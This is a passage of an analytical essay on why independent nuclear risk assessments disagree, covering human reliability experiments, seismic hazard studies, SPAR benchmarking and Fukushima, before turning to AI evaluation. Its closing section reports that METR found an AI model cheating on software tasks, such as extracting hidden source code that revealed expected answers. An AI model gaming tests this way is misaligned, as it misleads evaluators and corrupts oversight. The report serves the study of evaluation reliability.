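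| Auxiliary feedwater | Feed and bleed, including the number of relief valves; recovery of the main feedwater supply |
| Residual heat removal | Venting of the containment, and whether pumps still work afterwards; frequency of pipe breaks |
| Cooling water | Whether its loss can start an accident; connections to another unit; whether rooms need cooling |

To limit the problem, the group wanted each licensee to resolve its significant peer review findings, or show that they did not affect the index. It also selected about forty of the standard's supporting requirements for licensees to check their PRAs against, with notes on what to look for. One example was a support-system failure whose estimated frequency was less than a third of the generic value, as Salem's figure for service water probably was.

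The group did not ask for a higher capability category throughout. The index only needed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three, and for some human errors a simpler, more pessimistic Category I analysis would make the indicator turn white sooner.

Parry also mentions that NRC staff had proposed a "backstop" that did not depend on the PRA. It was a limit on the number of failures in three years, based on how many staff would normally expect. Reaching it would turn the indicator white regardless of the calculated index. In about a third of the 100 systems in the pilot, equipment failures alone would reach this limit before they pushed the index to 10⁻⁶. Including common-cause failure reduced the share to a fifth.

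### Looking for outliers among similar plants

To choose which PRAs the NRC should audit, the task group proposed comparing Birnbaum importances across plants of similar design. It had also considered setting an acceptable range for each important assumption, but this would have taken too much work, and an unusual assumption might have little effect on the index.

Licensees would present their importances at a workshop, and the NRC would rank the values. The standardised SPAR models would show how much variation to expect from the hardware. If a licensee's importance was unusually low, staff would first look for a good reason, such as an additional injection system, and would audit the PRA if they found none. The group thought it was too early to say how low a value had to be to count as an outlier.

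The pilot had already shown that comparing values can expose an odd one. When staff tabulated the normal time out of service for the four diesels at Hope Creek, three had baselines between 1.1 and 1.6 per cent, and the fourth had 9.6 per cent. Staff judged that figure much too high, though an unusually long outage might have explained it. The fourth diesel had recently been out of service only 1.2 per cent of the time, so the formula would have treated ordinary performance as a large improvement.

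A similar comparison could show that Team A's operator estimate is unusually low. Suppose ten plants share the invented design, and the other nine teams put the chance that the last operator action fails at 0.5. Each diesel at those nine plants has a Birnbaum importance of 9 × 10⁻⁵, five times the importance Team A calculated. A peer reviewer who saw only Team A's PRA might have accepted 0.1, but the NRC would have a reason to question it after comparing the plants.

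But if all ten teams used 0.1, none would stand out, even if operators really failed half the time. If only Team B used 0.5, its importances would be unusually high, but the proposed audits targeted low ones.

The pilot also contained an error that comparing plants could not reveal, because every licensee used the same table of industry failure rates for its baselines. The table supposedly represented 1995 to 1997, but its data came from the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s, when equipment failed two to four times as often. The inflated baselines could make every plant's current performance look better than it was. NRC staff found the error by checking the data's source, and recommended replacing the table with rates from 1999 to 2001.

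## What happened where the spread between teams was measured directly?

Most of the comparisons so far involved different plants, or an NRC model that relied partly on the licensee's model. But in two parts of a PRA, separate teams have answered the same question about the same case. One is human reliability analysis (HRA), which supplies figures like the 0.1 and 0.5 for the last operator action at the invented plant. The other is earthquake hazard analysis, which estimates how often shaking of a given strength will occur at a site. For HRA, researchers could also compare the teams' answers with what real crews did.

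In November 2006 the Commission asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to work with NRC staff and outside groups on the many competing HRA methods, and to propose either a single method for the agency or guidance on when to use each. The NRC also supported an international experiment that tested the methods against how crews performed in a simulator.

### Fourteen crews in a Norwegian simulator

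The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports the results of an experiment that the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, ran in a full-scope simulator of a Westinghouse PWR. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each responded to four simulated accidents. Thirteen HRA teams, from regulators, industry and research institutes, estimated the probability that a crew would fail at each of 15 actions. They produced 14 analyses. SPAR-H, the method in the NRC's own SPAR models, was the only one that two teams used.

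The organisers gave every team the same detailed description of the accidents and a strict definition of failure for each action. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions, and the assessment group reviewed the predictions before seeing how the crews had done.

Two of the accidents began with a ruptured steam generator tube and two with a total loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators turn into steam. Each pair had a simple and a complex version. In the complex tube rupture, the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak also failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the damaged steam generator as required. In the complex loss of feedwater, false level readings for two of the three steam generators hid the signal to start feed and bleed. Simulator problems left only ten crews to analyse, and seven of them did not start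 feed and bleed before the steam generators boiled dry.

| | Tube rupture | Loss of feedwater |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 9 | 6 |
| Crews analysed | 14 | 10 |
| Highest prediction divided by lowest, without the two extremes | Up to about 100 | About 10 or slightly more |

The ratios leave out the highest and lowest predictions for each action, so the full spread was wider. The ratio for loss of feedwater also excludes two actions whose definitions overlapped with the others. At the invented plant, a tenfold difference in the prediction for the last operator action would change the CDF tenfold.

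No method gave consistently high or low probabilities. A team might give one of the highest for one action and one of the lowest for the next. A common regulatory practice is to use a simple method for a first screening, on the assumption that it errs on the pessimistic side. The study found no support for that assumption, and it named SPAR-H and another simple method, ASEP, as examples.

### How close were the predictions?

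The teams generally gave higher failure probabilities to the actions that crews found harder, but many underestimated the probabilities for the hardest ones. Most teams expected trouble with feed and bleed in the complex accident and predicted failure probabilities above 0.1, but many predictions were still too low, given that seven of ten crews failed.

Many HRA teams then made the opposite mistake and overestimated the chance that crews would fail again. All seven crews that had missed the first deadline still started feed and bleed before the core would have been damaged. Most HRA teams had assumed, in line with normal practice, that a crew that fails once is more likely to fail again. In the simulator, the later task was easier because the crews had more time, the level readings had gone suspiciously flat, and nobody was still busy trying to restore the feedwater.

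For the easy actions, the experiment provided little evidence about which teams' predictions were right. If none of ten crews fails, the NRC calculates that the true failure probability could plausibly be anywhere between 0.0002 and 0.17, so predictions that differ by a factor of several hundred can all be consistent with that result. The researchers therefore gave more weight to whether a team had ranked the actions correctly and foreseen what would cause difficulty.

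The dispute between Teams A and B is easier to test because both teams estimated high probabilities. The table shows what testing ten crews could reveal about this dispute and a similar one over a much easier action.

| True probability of failure | Chance that no crew fails | Chance that three or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Team B) | 0.1 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 0.1 (Team A) | 35 per cent | 7 per cent |
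| 0.01 | 90 per cent | About 0.01 per cent |
| 0.001 | 99 per cent | Practically zero |

Ten crews would probably be enough to choose between 0.5 and 0.1, provided that the simulator reproduced the darkness and failed instruments that worry Team B. They would be almost no help in choosing between 0.01 and 0.001, even though those values differ by a factor of ten. The Halden experiment was limited to control-room actions, so it does not directly cover tasks elsewhere in the plant, such as connecting a portable pump, which mattered at V.C. Summer.

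### Why the HRA teams disagreed

Many HRA teams concentrated on whether the crew would recognise the accident and choose the right procedure, and paid less attention to the decisions operators make while following it. In the complex loss of feedwater, crews had the level trends on display but were so absorbed in the steps for restoring feedwater that they did not question the trends. In the complex tube rupture, one crew ran out of time to lower the reactor's pressure after a five-minute meeting about a minor coolant pump problem. The crews had trained well for this task and the procedure was sound, so an analyst who checked only the training and the procedure would have expected few problems.

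The teams also interpreted the same terms differently. In most HRA methods, the analyst rates performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, training and the quality of procedures that make an error more or less likely. When rating procedures, some analysts looked at the number and wording of the steps, while others considered whether the procedure suited the accident. The first group could give a good rating to a clear procedure that did not suit the accident.

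Some analysts understood the accident well enough to identify the conditions that later troubled the crews, but did not raise their failure probabilities to reflect them. Two methods, the American ATHEANA and the French MERMOS, ask analysts to write out how a crew might come to fail. These accounts were the most detailed and often matched what crews did, but the probabilities were not reliably better, because the methods offer no clear way to derive a probability from an account.

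A simple comparison of each team's own results, which HR-G6 in the ASME/ANS standard requires, should have revealed several of these faults. Yet some teams assigned probabilities within a factor of ten of each other to actions that differed greatly in difficulty, which suggests that they had not made this comparison. The NRC concluded that analysts needed guidance on how to do it, whatever method they used.

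Because nearly every team had its own method, the experiment could not show how much of the spread came from the methods and how much from the people applying them.

### Nine teams, four methods

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a second experiment on this question, in which nine HRA teams analysed accidents for the training simulator of an American PWR. Two teams used ATHEANA, two used SPAR-H and two used ASEP. The other three used versions of an EPRI approach that combines decision trees with estimates of how long operators need. This time, the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers.

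Only four crews took part, and one of them could not complete one of the accident scenarios. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports the failure counts.

| What the crew had to deal with | Crews that failed | Highest prediction divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling and seal water for the reactor coolant pumps | 4 of 4 | About 10–30 |
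| Tube rupture after a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 | About 10–30 |
| Feed and bleed after a loss of feedwater | 0 of 4 | About 10–30 |
| Tube rupture with no complications | 0 of 3 | About 1,000 |

Many teams again underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest action. The teams' estimates varied most for the easiest action, although all nine teams had correctly identified it as the easiest. Liao and colleagues suggest that HRA analysts have not agreed on how often a crew fails when conditions are good. This is a problem for PRA because many of the operator actions in a model are fairly simple, and simulator runs with a few crews give the least information about these actions.

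Teams that shared a method mostly came within a factor of ten of each other, though SPAR-H was somewhat less consistent than the other methods. But two teams will usually differ by less than the full range of all nine, even if they use different methods. If the logarithms of the predictions follow a normal distribution and nine teams span a factor of 10 to 30, two teams picked at random will differ by a factor of about two to four on average. The results therefore give little reason to think that prescribing one of these methods would have brought the teams much closer together.

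Some of the agreement was also accidental. The two ASEP teams produced similar patterns of results, but for feed and bleed, one attributed nearly all the risk to carrying out the action, while the other gave much more weight to the diagnosis. A plant might therefore redesign its controls if it followed the first team's analysis but change its training if it followed the second's.

Forester and colleagues traced other differences to decisions that the methods left to the analyst:

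- ASEP takes the probability of a failed diagnosis from a curve that depends on the time available. One team noticed procedural steps that would delay the crew and the other did not, and on such a curve a small difference in time can make a large difference in probability.
- Both ASEP teams interviewed trainers about the hardest action. One came away thinking that the crews' experience would help them, and the other that their training was inadequate.
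- Some analysts allowed for the chance that a crew would notice and correct its own mistake. Others left this out because they preferred a pessimistic result.
- One team using the EPRI approach misunderstood the definition of an action and gave it a much lower probability than the other two did.

The spread was smaller overall than at Halden. The plant visits may have helped, and analysts from American organisations may have been better at predicting how American crews would perform. But some of the analysts had taken part in both experiments, and most of the others knew the earlier results, so they had a better idea of what the organisers would look for. A licensee's analysts normally get no such feedback, because they rarely learn how real crews perform in the accidents they model.

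### IDHEAS

The Halden results showed that no single method was best at everything, and the NRC and EPRI decided to combine the strengths of several. They called the result IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, and designed it partly to reduce the differences between analysts.

The first version, IDHEAS At-Power, covers accidents that begin inside a plant at full power. The analysts describe the accident, define the action and check that it is feasible in the time available. They then draw a diagram of the critical tasks, the routes a crew might take through its procedures and the points where it could recover from a mistake. For each task, they choose from a list of 15 ways a crew can fail, such as missing or misreading information. Each has a decision tree, with questions about the conditions that matter most for that type of failure. A panel of experts has already estimated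 a probability for every path through every tree, so two teams that give the same answers get the same number.

*Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method* (Liao, Morrow and colleagues, 2016) gives preliminary results of a test with five actions. The researchers recruited two teams from industry and two from the NRC, and trained them for two days. The project's own staff acted as a fifth team. The recruited teams could all interview the same operator, and none saw the probabilities attached to the paths until they had finished.

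| Action | Highest prediction divided by lowest, five teams |
|---|---|
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator, no complications | About 100 |
| Start feed and bleed despite a misleading flow reading | About 10 |
| Restore cooling to the coolant pump seals after a fire | About 10 |
| Stop the coolant pumps after losing seal cooling | About 10 |
| Lower the pressure after the seals have failed | About 1,000 |

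The first two actions came from the American experiment, so the results can be compared directly. The spread fell from a factor of about 1,000 to about 100 for the simple tube rupture, and from between 10 and 30 to about 10 for feed and bleed. However, five teams normally span a narrower range than nine. On the same assumption as before, the older spreads would have been about 220 for the tube rupture and 6 to 15 for feed and bleed with only five teams. After that adjustment, there is a modest improvement for the tube rupture and no detectable improvement for feed and bleed.

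The test made it easier to see where the teams' analyses differed. For feed and bleed, all five teams agreed on the most likely way for a crew to fail, but between them they chose three neighbouring paths through the same decision tree, which separated their results by a factor of ten. For restoring the seal cooling, two teams made identical choices and got the same number. A third got a higher number because it had counted the effect of missing instrument readings twice. A reviewer could correct the double counting and ask each team to justify its path.

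A shared set of trees did not help when the teams disagreed about the accident itself. Liao and colleagues asked the teams how likely they thought each failure was before the teams learned their calculated results. The teams' expectations for lowering the pressure after a seal failure already differed widely, and the calculated results showed the same disagreement. For stopping the coolant pumps, the teams arrived at similar numbers but disagreed about the most likely cause of failure.

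Nearly all the predictions for the first two actions were consistent with the American crews' behaviour, but so few crews took part that the test was easy to pass. The test also left out parts of the method, including how it treats uncertainty about time and the links between one failure and the next, which had caused trouble at Halden.

The NRC has since developed a general version, IDHEAS-G, and a simpler one for its own analysts, IDHEAS-ECA. The 2016 results do not show whether IDHEAS-ECA would narrow the spread, because it is structured differently. The agency's handbook still covers both IDHEAS-ECA and SPAR-H, nineteen years after the Commission's request.

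### Two earthquake studies of the same sites

Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and few instruments have recorded one at close range. Scientists disagree about where the next might occur, how large it could be and how quickly the shaking fades with distance. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory (for the NRC) and EPRI (for the industry) each asked experts for their judgements and combined them into estimates of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites across the region.

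The two studies, both complete by 1989, drew on much the same science, but Livermore's mean estimates were generally far higher than EPRI's. The medians were closer. A mean is very sensitive to a single extreme opinion. In an invented example, five experts estimate how often severe shaking will hit a site.

| | Four experts | Fifth expert | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 10⁻⁵ per year | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
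| Study 1, after the fifth expert reconsiders | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Study 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

Study 1's mean is 21 times higher than Study 2's because of one person's estimate. Changing that estimate to 10⁻⁴ reduces the ratio to less than three. One of the five ground-motion experts at Livermore also raised the mean, by favouring a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others did.

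In 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again, taking more care over how they expressed their uncertainty. The revised estimates, which the NRC published for 69 sites, were considerably lower and closer to EPRI's. The laboratory had changed how it collected and combined opinions, so much of the original gap had come from its earlier procedure.

### The seismic committee's process

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to find out why the studies had disagreed. Robert Budnitz chaired it, and George Apostolakis, who later questioned the standardised data in the SPAR models, was a member. In its 1997 report, NUREG/CR-6372, the committee concluded that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

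The committee separated roles that earlier studies had often mixed. A proponent argues for a particular model, often their own. An evaluator weighs all the credible models, including those of rivals, and says how much support each deserves. An integrator combines the evaluations into a single distribution, which should represent the range of views the wider scientific community would hold if all its members had studied the evidence. An evaluator must therefore be prepared to justify giving little or no weight to a colleague's model, and to hear objections to their own.

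It also defined four levels of study, so that a licensee could spend less on a minor question than on a contentious one.

| Level | Who evaluates the models | How they consult other experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator, alone or with a small team | By reading the literature |
| 2 | The same | By also contacting proponents and other specialists |
| 3 | The same | By bringing them together to debate at workshops |
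| 4 | A panel of evaluators, with a facilitator who integrates their views | At workshops, where the panel members also challenge each other |

For the more complex studies, the committee wanted reviewers to follow the work from the start, so that they could object to the choice of experts or the handling of an extreme opinion while there was still time to change it. A peer review under the ASME/ANS standard, by contrast, normally begins once the PRA exists, when a change of approach would be much more expensive. But reviewers who are involved from the start may find it harder to criticise a result they helped to shape.

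The committee's process made a joint study possible. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI sponsored a Level 3 model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, published in 2012, and a joint model of ground motion followed in 2018. Licensees and the NRC can now start from the same models instead of conflicting sets of curves. But there are no longer two separate studies to compare, so the change does not show that independent teams following the process would agree.

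A shared process did not settle the science either. NRC and EPRI's *Workshop on the Treatment of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Uncertainties* (2012) collected 22 issues in earthquake PRAs. The participants ranked the estimation of ground motion, the effect of a site's soil on the shaking, and human error during an earthquake as highly significant. The rankings were subjective, but they came from specialists who had seen 15 years of work since the committee's report.

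A critic can argue that a prescribed process produces agreement without adding knowledge. If most scientists share a mistaken idea about how shaking fades with distance, evaluators who represent the community faithfully will include the mistake, and a second panel would probably do the same. The committee answers that it did not ask experts to agree. An integrator is supposed to preserve their disagreement as a wide distribution, so two good studies would both report that the hazard is very uncertain. That is more useful to a regulator than two confident but conflicting answers. However, it protects against a shared mistake only if at least one evaluator has given some weight to the model that turns out to be right.

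## Have whole-plant risk estimates converged, and would that make them right?

Operator error and earthquake hazard are only two parts of a PRA. Testing whether whole-plant estimates have converged would require several teams to model the same plant without seeing one another's work, both before and after the NRC's reforms. The European exercises of the 1980s are an example of the earlier comparison. In the later one, new teams would follow the ASME/ANS standard and go through peer review. Both comparisons would have to cover cut sets as well as total core damage frequency (CDF), because two teams can reach the same total for different reasons.

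Even then, a small experiment could mislead. Suppose each half has five teams and their estimates follow a lognormal distribution. If a typical team in the first half differed from the group's average by a factor of 10, that factor would have to fall to about 2.5 in the second half for the drop to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Comparisons between the NRC's models and the licensees', and between figures published in different decades, give less direct evidence.

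### Benchmarking SPAR against the licensees' PRAs

At the November 2005 subcommittee meeting, Robert Buell of the Idaho National Laboratory explained how his team compared a SPAR model with the licensee's PRA. According to the NRC transcript, licensees typically supplied between 10,000 and 40,000 cut sets. The analysts matched about 150 of the most important events in the PRA with their equivalents in the SPAR model, then looked for the causes of any differences. They could stop once three kinds of result were close enough.

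| Result | Figures per plant | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total CDF | 1 | Within a factor of two |
| Probability of core damage after each initiating event | About 15 | SPAR figure between half and three times the licensee's |
| Birnbaum importance of the matched events | About 150 | Average distance of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale that gives important events more weight |

Buell said the team had chosen these limits based on how much effort the work would take. The limits showed that the analysts had spent enough time on the differences, but not that either model was right.

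For the St. Lucie plant in Florida, the average distance was 1.9 at the start. The analysts first corrected the logic of the SPAR model, using what they learned from the licensee's cut sets. They then temporarily replaced SPAR's probabilities with the licensee's to see what differences in logic remained. The importances moved closer together at each step. By the end, most of the high importances agreed well. The low ones were still scattered, but John Schroeder said reconciling them was not worth the time.

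The largest remaining differences had clear explanations. In the SPAR model, grid power was less likely to return in time, which made the diesels more important. Feed and bleed also needed two relief valves instead of one, so losing one electrical supply would disable it. Buell's team left both in place. These differences barely affected the total CDF, but they would matter if one of those components failed and the NRC had to judge how serious the failure was.

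Across the plants in Buell's comparison, the SPAR CDF averaged 1.1 times the licensee's when both models used the licensee's data. With SPAR's own data, it was usually lower than the licensee's. SPAR used more recent records, in which diesels and steam-driven pumps failed less often and fewer disturbances shut reactors down.

The ratio of 1.1 is weak evidence of convergence. Buell reported little scatter around it, but he did not present the calculation as rigorous. His team had also corrected the SPAR models using the licensees' cut sets, inserted the licensees' data, and treated agreement within a factor of two as a signal to stop.

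The method also hid disagreements about operators. George Apostolakis, the chairman, was surprised that human error was missing from the laboratory's list of important modelling issues. He recalled that in the Individual Plant Examinations, one licensee put the probability of failing to start boron injection at 10⁻⁶ or lower, while licensees of almost identical plants put it at 10⁻³. Schroeder replied that inserting the licensee's probabilities removed such differences from the comparison by design. The analysts checked only that both models included the action and that it affected the rest of each model in the same way. Teams A and B would have passed that check for the last operator action, even though their estimates differed by a factor of five.

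### A comparison of 3,000 components

At the same meeting, Donald Dube of the NRC described a broader comparison, made before licensees adopted the Mitigating Systems Performance Index. His team compared the licensees' importance values with SPAR values for some 3,000 components at about a hundred plants. They sorted the components into about 30 groups of similar design and identified some 260 components for which the two values differed greatly.

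After examining these, they were left with an average of less than one issue per plant in the licensees' PRAs. In 14 cases, the licensee had cut off the calculation too early, discarding so many rare cut sets that the results might not have settled. In nine, the estimated frequency of losing grid power looked too low. One of those plants was in the middle of the area affected by the 2003 northeast blackout, yet its estimate was about a tenth of the normal value.

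For plants with about three diesels, the licensees' importances covered much the same range as the SPAR values. All the SPAR models use the same data and methods, so Dube attributed their range to real differences between plants. If licensees' choices of data and method had added much variation, the licensees' range should have been wider than the SPAR range. Thomas Kress, a committee member, objected that differences in design, data and method might have offset one another.

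Dube's argument is stronger evidence against large modelling differences than against moderate ones. If design alone made a typical importance differ from the average by a factor of 5, and modelling choices independently added another factor of 5, the range would be about 40 per cent wider on a logarithmic scale, which an analyst would probably notice. If modelling choices added a factor of 2, the range would be only 9 per cent wider.

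Two differences cancelled in another group, the pumps that help cool the core after a small loss of coolant. The SPAR models used a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year for this event, whereas most licensees used 2 to 3 × 10⁻³. Dube thought the licensees had also counted stuck relief valves and failed pump seals. Because of SPAR's lower frequency, its importances for these pumps were generally lower than the licensees'. At one plant, however, the two were almost identical. With the licensees' usual frequency, the SPAR figure for that plant could have been at least five times higher, and the licensee's would have looked suspiciously low. Michael Cheok of the NRC pointed out that anyone who compared only the two figures would have seen no problem.

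### The joint work of the NRC and EPRI

The NRC and EPRI concentrated on three issues: accidents that start in support systems, loss of grid power, and emergency cooling after the containment has failed (Schroeder, Henry and Ma, 2013, *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies*).

Operating experience gives little guidance on how often support systems fail. The NRC's records contained no complete loss of service water and only one possible loss of component cooling water. If those records covered 3,000 reactor-years and the true frequency of losing service water were 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, as Dube estimated from experience, there would be a 30 per cent chance of seeing no loss. At least one licensee had calculated a frequency below 10⁻⁶, which the records could not rule out either.

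When analysts applied the joint NRC and EPRI fault-tree method to SPAR models, the frequencies were still typically higher than the licensees', mainly because of common-cause failure. The working group had not agreed on how to estimate common-cause failure rates. It also left open how to account for dirty water in cooling systems that draw from a river or the sea, and how to calculate the importance of equipment whose failure can both start an accident and hamper the response.

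The two sides had therefore agreed on the structure of the model but not on the input that dominated the result.

The work was also incomplete in April 2013, when some SPAR models still lacked the new fault trees or used non-standard ones, although the NRC reported two years later that it had introduced the method everywhere. Many models did not yet include a loss of grid power that follows the plant's own shutdown. EPRI had other priorities by then, so the Idaho team continued with the SPAR models alone.

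### Have published estimates fallen since the 1990s?

*Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collects core damage frequencies that American licensees reported when applying to extend their licences, mostly in the 2000s and 2010s. The figures are for pressurised water reactors at full power and exclude earthquakes, fires and, where possible, internal floods. They tend to be lower than those in the Individual Plant Examinations.

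Estimates can fall without converging. Those for the 26 American reactors on the list range from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ at Comanche Peak to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ at V.C. Summer, a ratio of about 46. Among Westinghouse plants with four cooling loops, the ratio is still 28.

Some similar plants have closer estimates. Callaway and Wolf Creek, which were built to one design, have CDFs of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. However, these figures may leave out the flood for which their analysts' estimates had differed by a factor of ten. At Indian Point, the total for Unit 3 was once 27 per cent higher than that for Unit 2, but in the later figures Unit 2's was 42 per cent higher. Work on the plants, different modelling or the treatment of floods could have reversed the order, and the totals do not show which.

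Part of the general fall in the estimates probably reflects a real fall in risk. Equipment fails less often than it did in the 1970s and 1980s, and some licensees have installed extra safeguards. For example, Dube's team found that some plants had an independent way to cool the seals of the reactor coolant pumps, which makes the diesel generators less critical.

But licensees also have a reason to refine their models selectively. Schroeder noticed that near-identical plants used different success criteria for feed and bleed. One licensee's CDF was acceptable even assuming that two relief valves were needed, so it did no further analysis. Another's was too high under that assumption, so it paid for an expensive calculation showing that one valve was enough. The calculation may well have been correct, and Dube thought that real differences in pumps and valves explained some of the variation.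 But if licensees look harder for pessimistic assumptions than for optimistic ones, published CDFs will fall even when nothing at the plants has changed.

Narukawa and colleagues do not separate these effects for the American plants, but the effect of modelling is easier to see in Japan. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japanese licensees added emergency equipment, including a separate backup facility that roughly halved the CDF in one assessment. Yet many of the CDFs they now report are higher than those from 2004. If the plants have become safer, the rise must come from changes in the PRAs' data, assumptions or scope.

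Even the new Japanese core damage frequencies (CDFs) are very low, averaging 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for 11 reactors. Narukawa and colleagues say they are about a tenth of the American ones, although the individual plants they list put the figure at one-seventh. They could not explain the gap by equipment alone, since some American plants have similar features. Japanese failure rates for several important components are also lower, in some cases by a factor of ten. Narukawa and colleagues conclude that the low CDFs are not direct measures of safety.

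The highest Japanese estimate is less than six times the lowest, while the highest American estimate is 46 times the lowest. The Japanese estimates agree more closely partly because the reactors have similar designs from one manufacturer. Twin units also have identical figures, so the 11 reactors provide only seven separate estimates, from three companies. The people who studied the Japanese figures do not treat them as more trustworthy than the American ones, as they would if close agreement were enough to show that estimates were right.

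### How teams can agree and still be wrong

Some errors affect only one team, and others affect every team that uses the same data or makes the same omission:

estimate = true CDF × shared error × team's own error

When a regulator divides one team's estimate by another's, any error the teams share cancels, so the spread between estimates depends only on each team's own errors. In the example below, the true core damage frequency (CDF) is 10⁻⁴, and a shared error makes every estimate ten times too low. A reform cuts each team's own error from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5.

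| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 |
| After the reform | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.25 |

The teams agree much more closely after the reform, but Team 2's estimate is now further from the truth, because its own error had partly offset the error all the teams share. A cautious regulator who always used the higher estimate would have been better off before the reform.

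At the 2005 meeting, Apostolakis gave a possible example of a shared error in data. At one plant, surprisingly many components had failure rates above the 95th percentile of the generic distributions in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Poor maintenance at the plant might have explained one or two of these, but with so many, the generic data may have been too optimistic. Every team that relied on those data would then have had the same problem.

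Shared success criteria can have the same effect, as can benchmarking if analysts adjust one model to match another that is wrong. Shared omissions can also have this effect. According to Apostolakis, analysts were surprised to learn, only around 1990, that the risk during shutdown was comparable to the risk at power. Before then, two teams that had modelled only full power could have agreed perfectly while leaving out about half the total risk.

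### Fukushima and a SPAR model

*When Model Meets Reality* (Ma, 2013) compared a SPAR model with the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. It traced what happened at Units 1, 2 and 3 through the NRC's model of a typical BWR similar to Units 2 and 3. This model was one of the few SPAR models that continued past core damage into Level 2.

The earthquake cut off grid power and the diesel generators started. About fifty minutes later, tsunamis flooded the buildings and disabled the generators. Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once and received no water for about 14 hours. At Unit 2, a steam-driven pump ran for nearly 70 hours. Ma found a path through the event trees for each reactor, with a fast loss of cooling at Unit 1 and a slower one at the other two. Ma called the model robust.

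The match was less good after core damage:

- The model did not include hydrogen explosions, or the radioactivity that escapes when operators vent the containment.
- It did not reflect how trouble at one reactor affects another. The explosion at Unit 1 opened a panel in the Unit 2 building and made it harder to restore power.
- It classed all three releases as early. At Unit 3 the release came after about 46 hours, long after the first evacuations had finished.

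Ma worked at the laboratory that builds the SPAR models and already knew how the accident had unfolded. Finding a path in the model that matches the accident afterwards is much easier than predicting one. The exercise also did not test the model's frequencies. An event tree has a branch for the loss of both diesels whether or not the analysts have thought of a tsunami, but the probability given to that branch depends on which causes they considered.

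At the invented plant, Team B estimates the probability that both diesels fail at 0.0024. In an accident that floods both diesels, that probability is 1, more than 400 times higher. Teams A and B could agree on shared maintenance errors and still badly underestimate the risk if neither had considered flooding from the sea.

### Can anyone verify such small numbers?

Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that reactor risk assessments do not deserve the authority that regulators and courts give them, because engineers cannot check the claims in these assessments the way they check most others. They do not accuse the analysts of incompetence or dishonesty.

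People trust engineers partly because their work seems objective and partly because it visibly succeeds. Sociologists of science have shown that every test or model relies on judgements about how well it represents reality. This reliance seldom matters for bridges and phones, because bad judgements soon lead to failures. Reactor accidents are too rare to provide the same check. The 95 American reactors would have to run for about 32,000 years without core damage to show with 95 per cent confidence that their average core damage frequency (CDF) is below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

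Downer and Ramana add that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than officially predicted. The size of the gap depends on which prediction is used. If reactors worldwide had accumulated about 15,000 reactor-years by 2011, then Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima amount to one accident in 3,000 to 5,000 reactor-years, depending on whether Fukushima counts as three meltdowns or one. This is more than 300 times the rate of one in 1.6 million years that the manufacturer claimed for a new French design, though no reactor of that design was running by 2011. It is 11 to 19 times the estimated rate for the American PWRs on Narukawa and colleagues' list, but those estimates exclude earthquakes, which started the Fukushima accident.

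The criticism is strongest when governments use a low risk estimate to treat a Fukushima-scale disaster as hypothetical. Downer and Ramana point out that US emergency plans include evacuation zones and stocks of medicine for minor leaks but not for more serious accidents. An estimate that nobody can verify is a poor reason not to prepare for serious accidents.

One reply is that regulators can use PRA for more modest purposes. Reviewers often need to know only whether a doubtful number could change the decision. In one request Apostolakis had seen, the licensee set the relevant human error probability at 0.5. Raising it to 1 would not have changed the decision, so the reviewers did not need the true value. The NRC also requires defence in depth and safety margins, whatever the calculated risk.

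Narukawa and colleagues likewise see no need to complete a PRA before using it, provided that analysts are open about their data and assumptions. But they warn that a PRA that underestimates risk can be used to justify leaving a plant as it is.

The reply is only partly convincing, because the NRC's limits on CDF and ΔCDF are absolute numbers, and relative judgements can be wrong too. An error that multiplies every result by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, but most errors affect some accidents more than others. For example, the invented licensee might compare testing its diesels less often with changing a valve that matters only after a pipe break. Both teams estimate that the valve change would add 10⁻⁶ a year to CDF. Team A calculates 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the diesel change and considers the valve change riskier, while Team B calculates 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ and considers the diesel change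 riskier. If neither model includes tsunamis, both teams will also undervalue a flood wall.

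## What could an AI regulator copy?

Test results for one AI model can differ as widely as two teams' estimates for one nuclear plant, even when a single organisation runs every test. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

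| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
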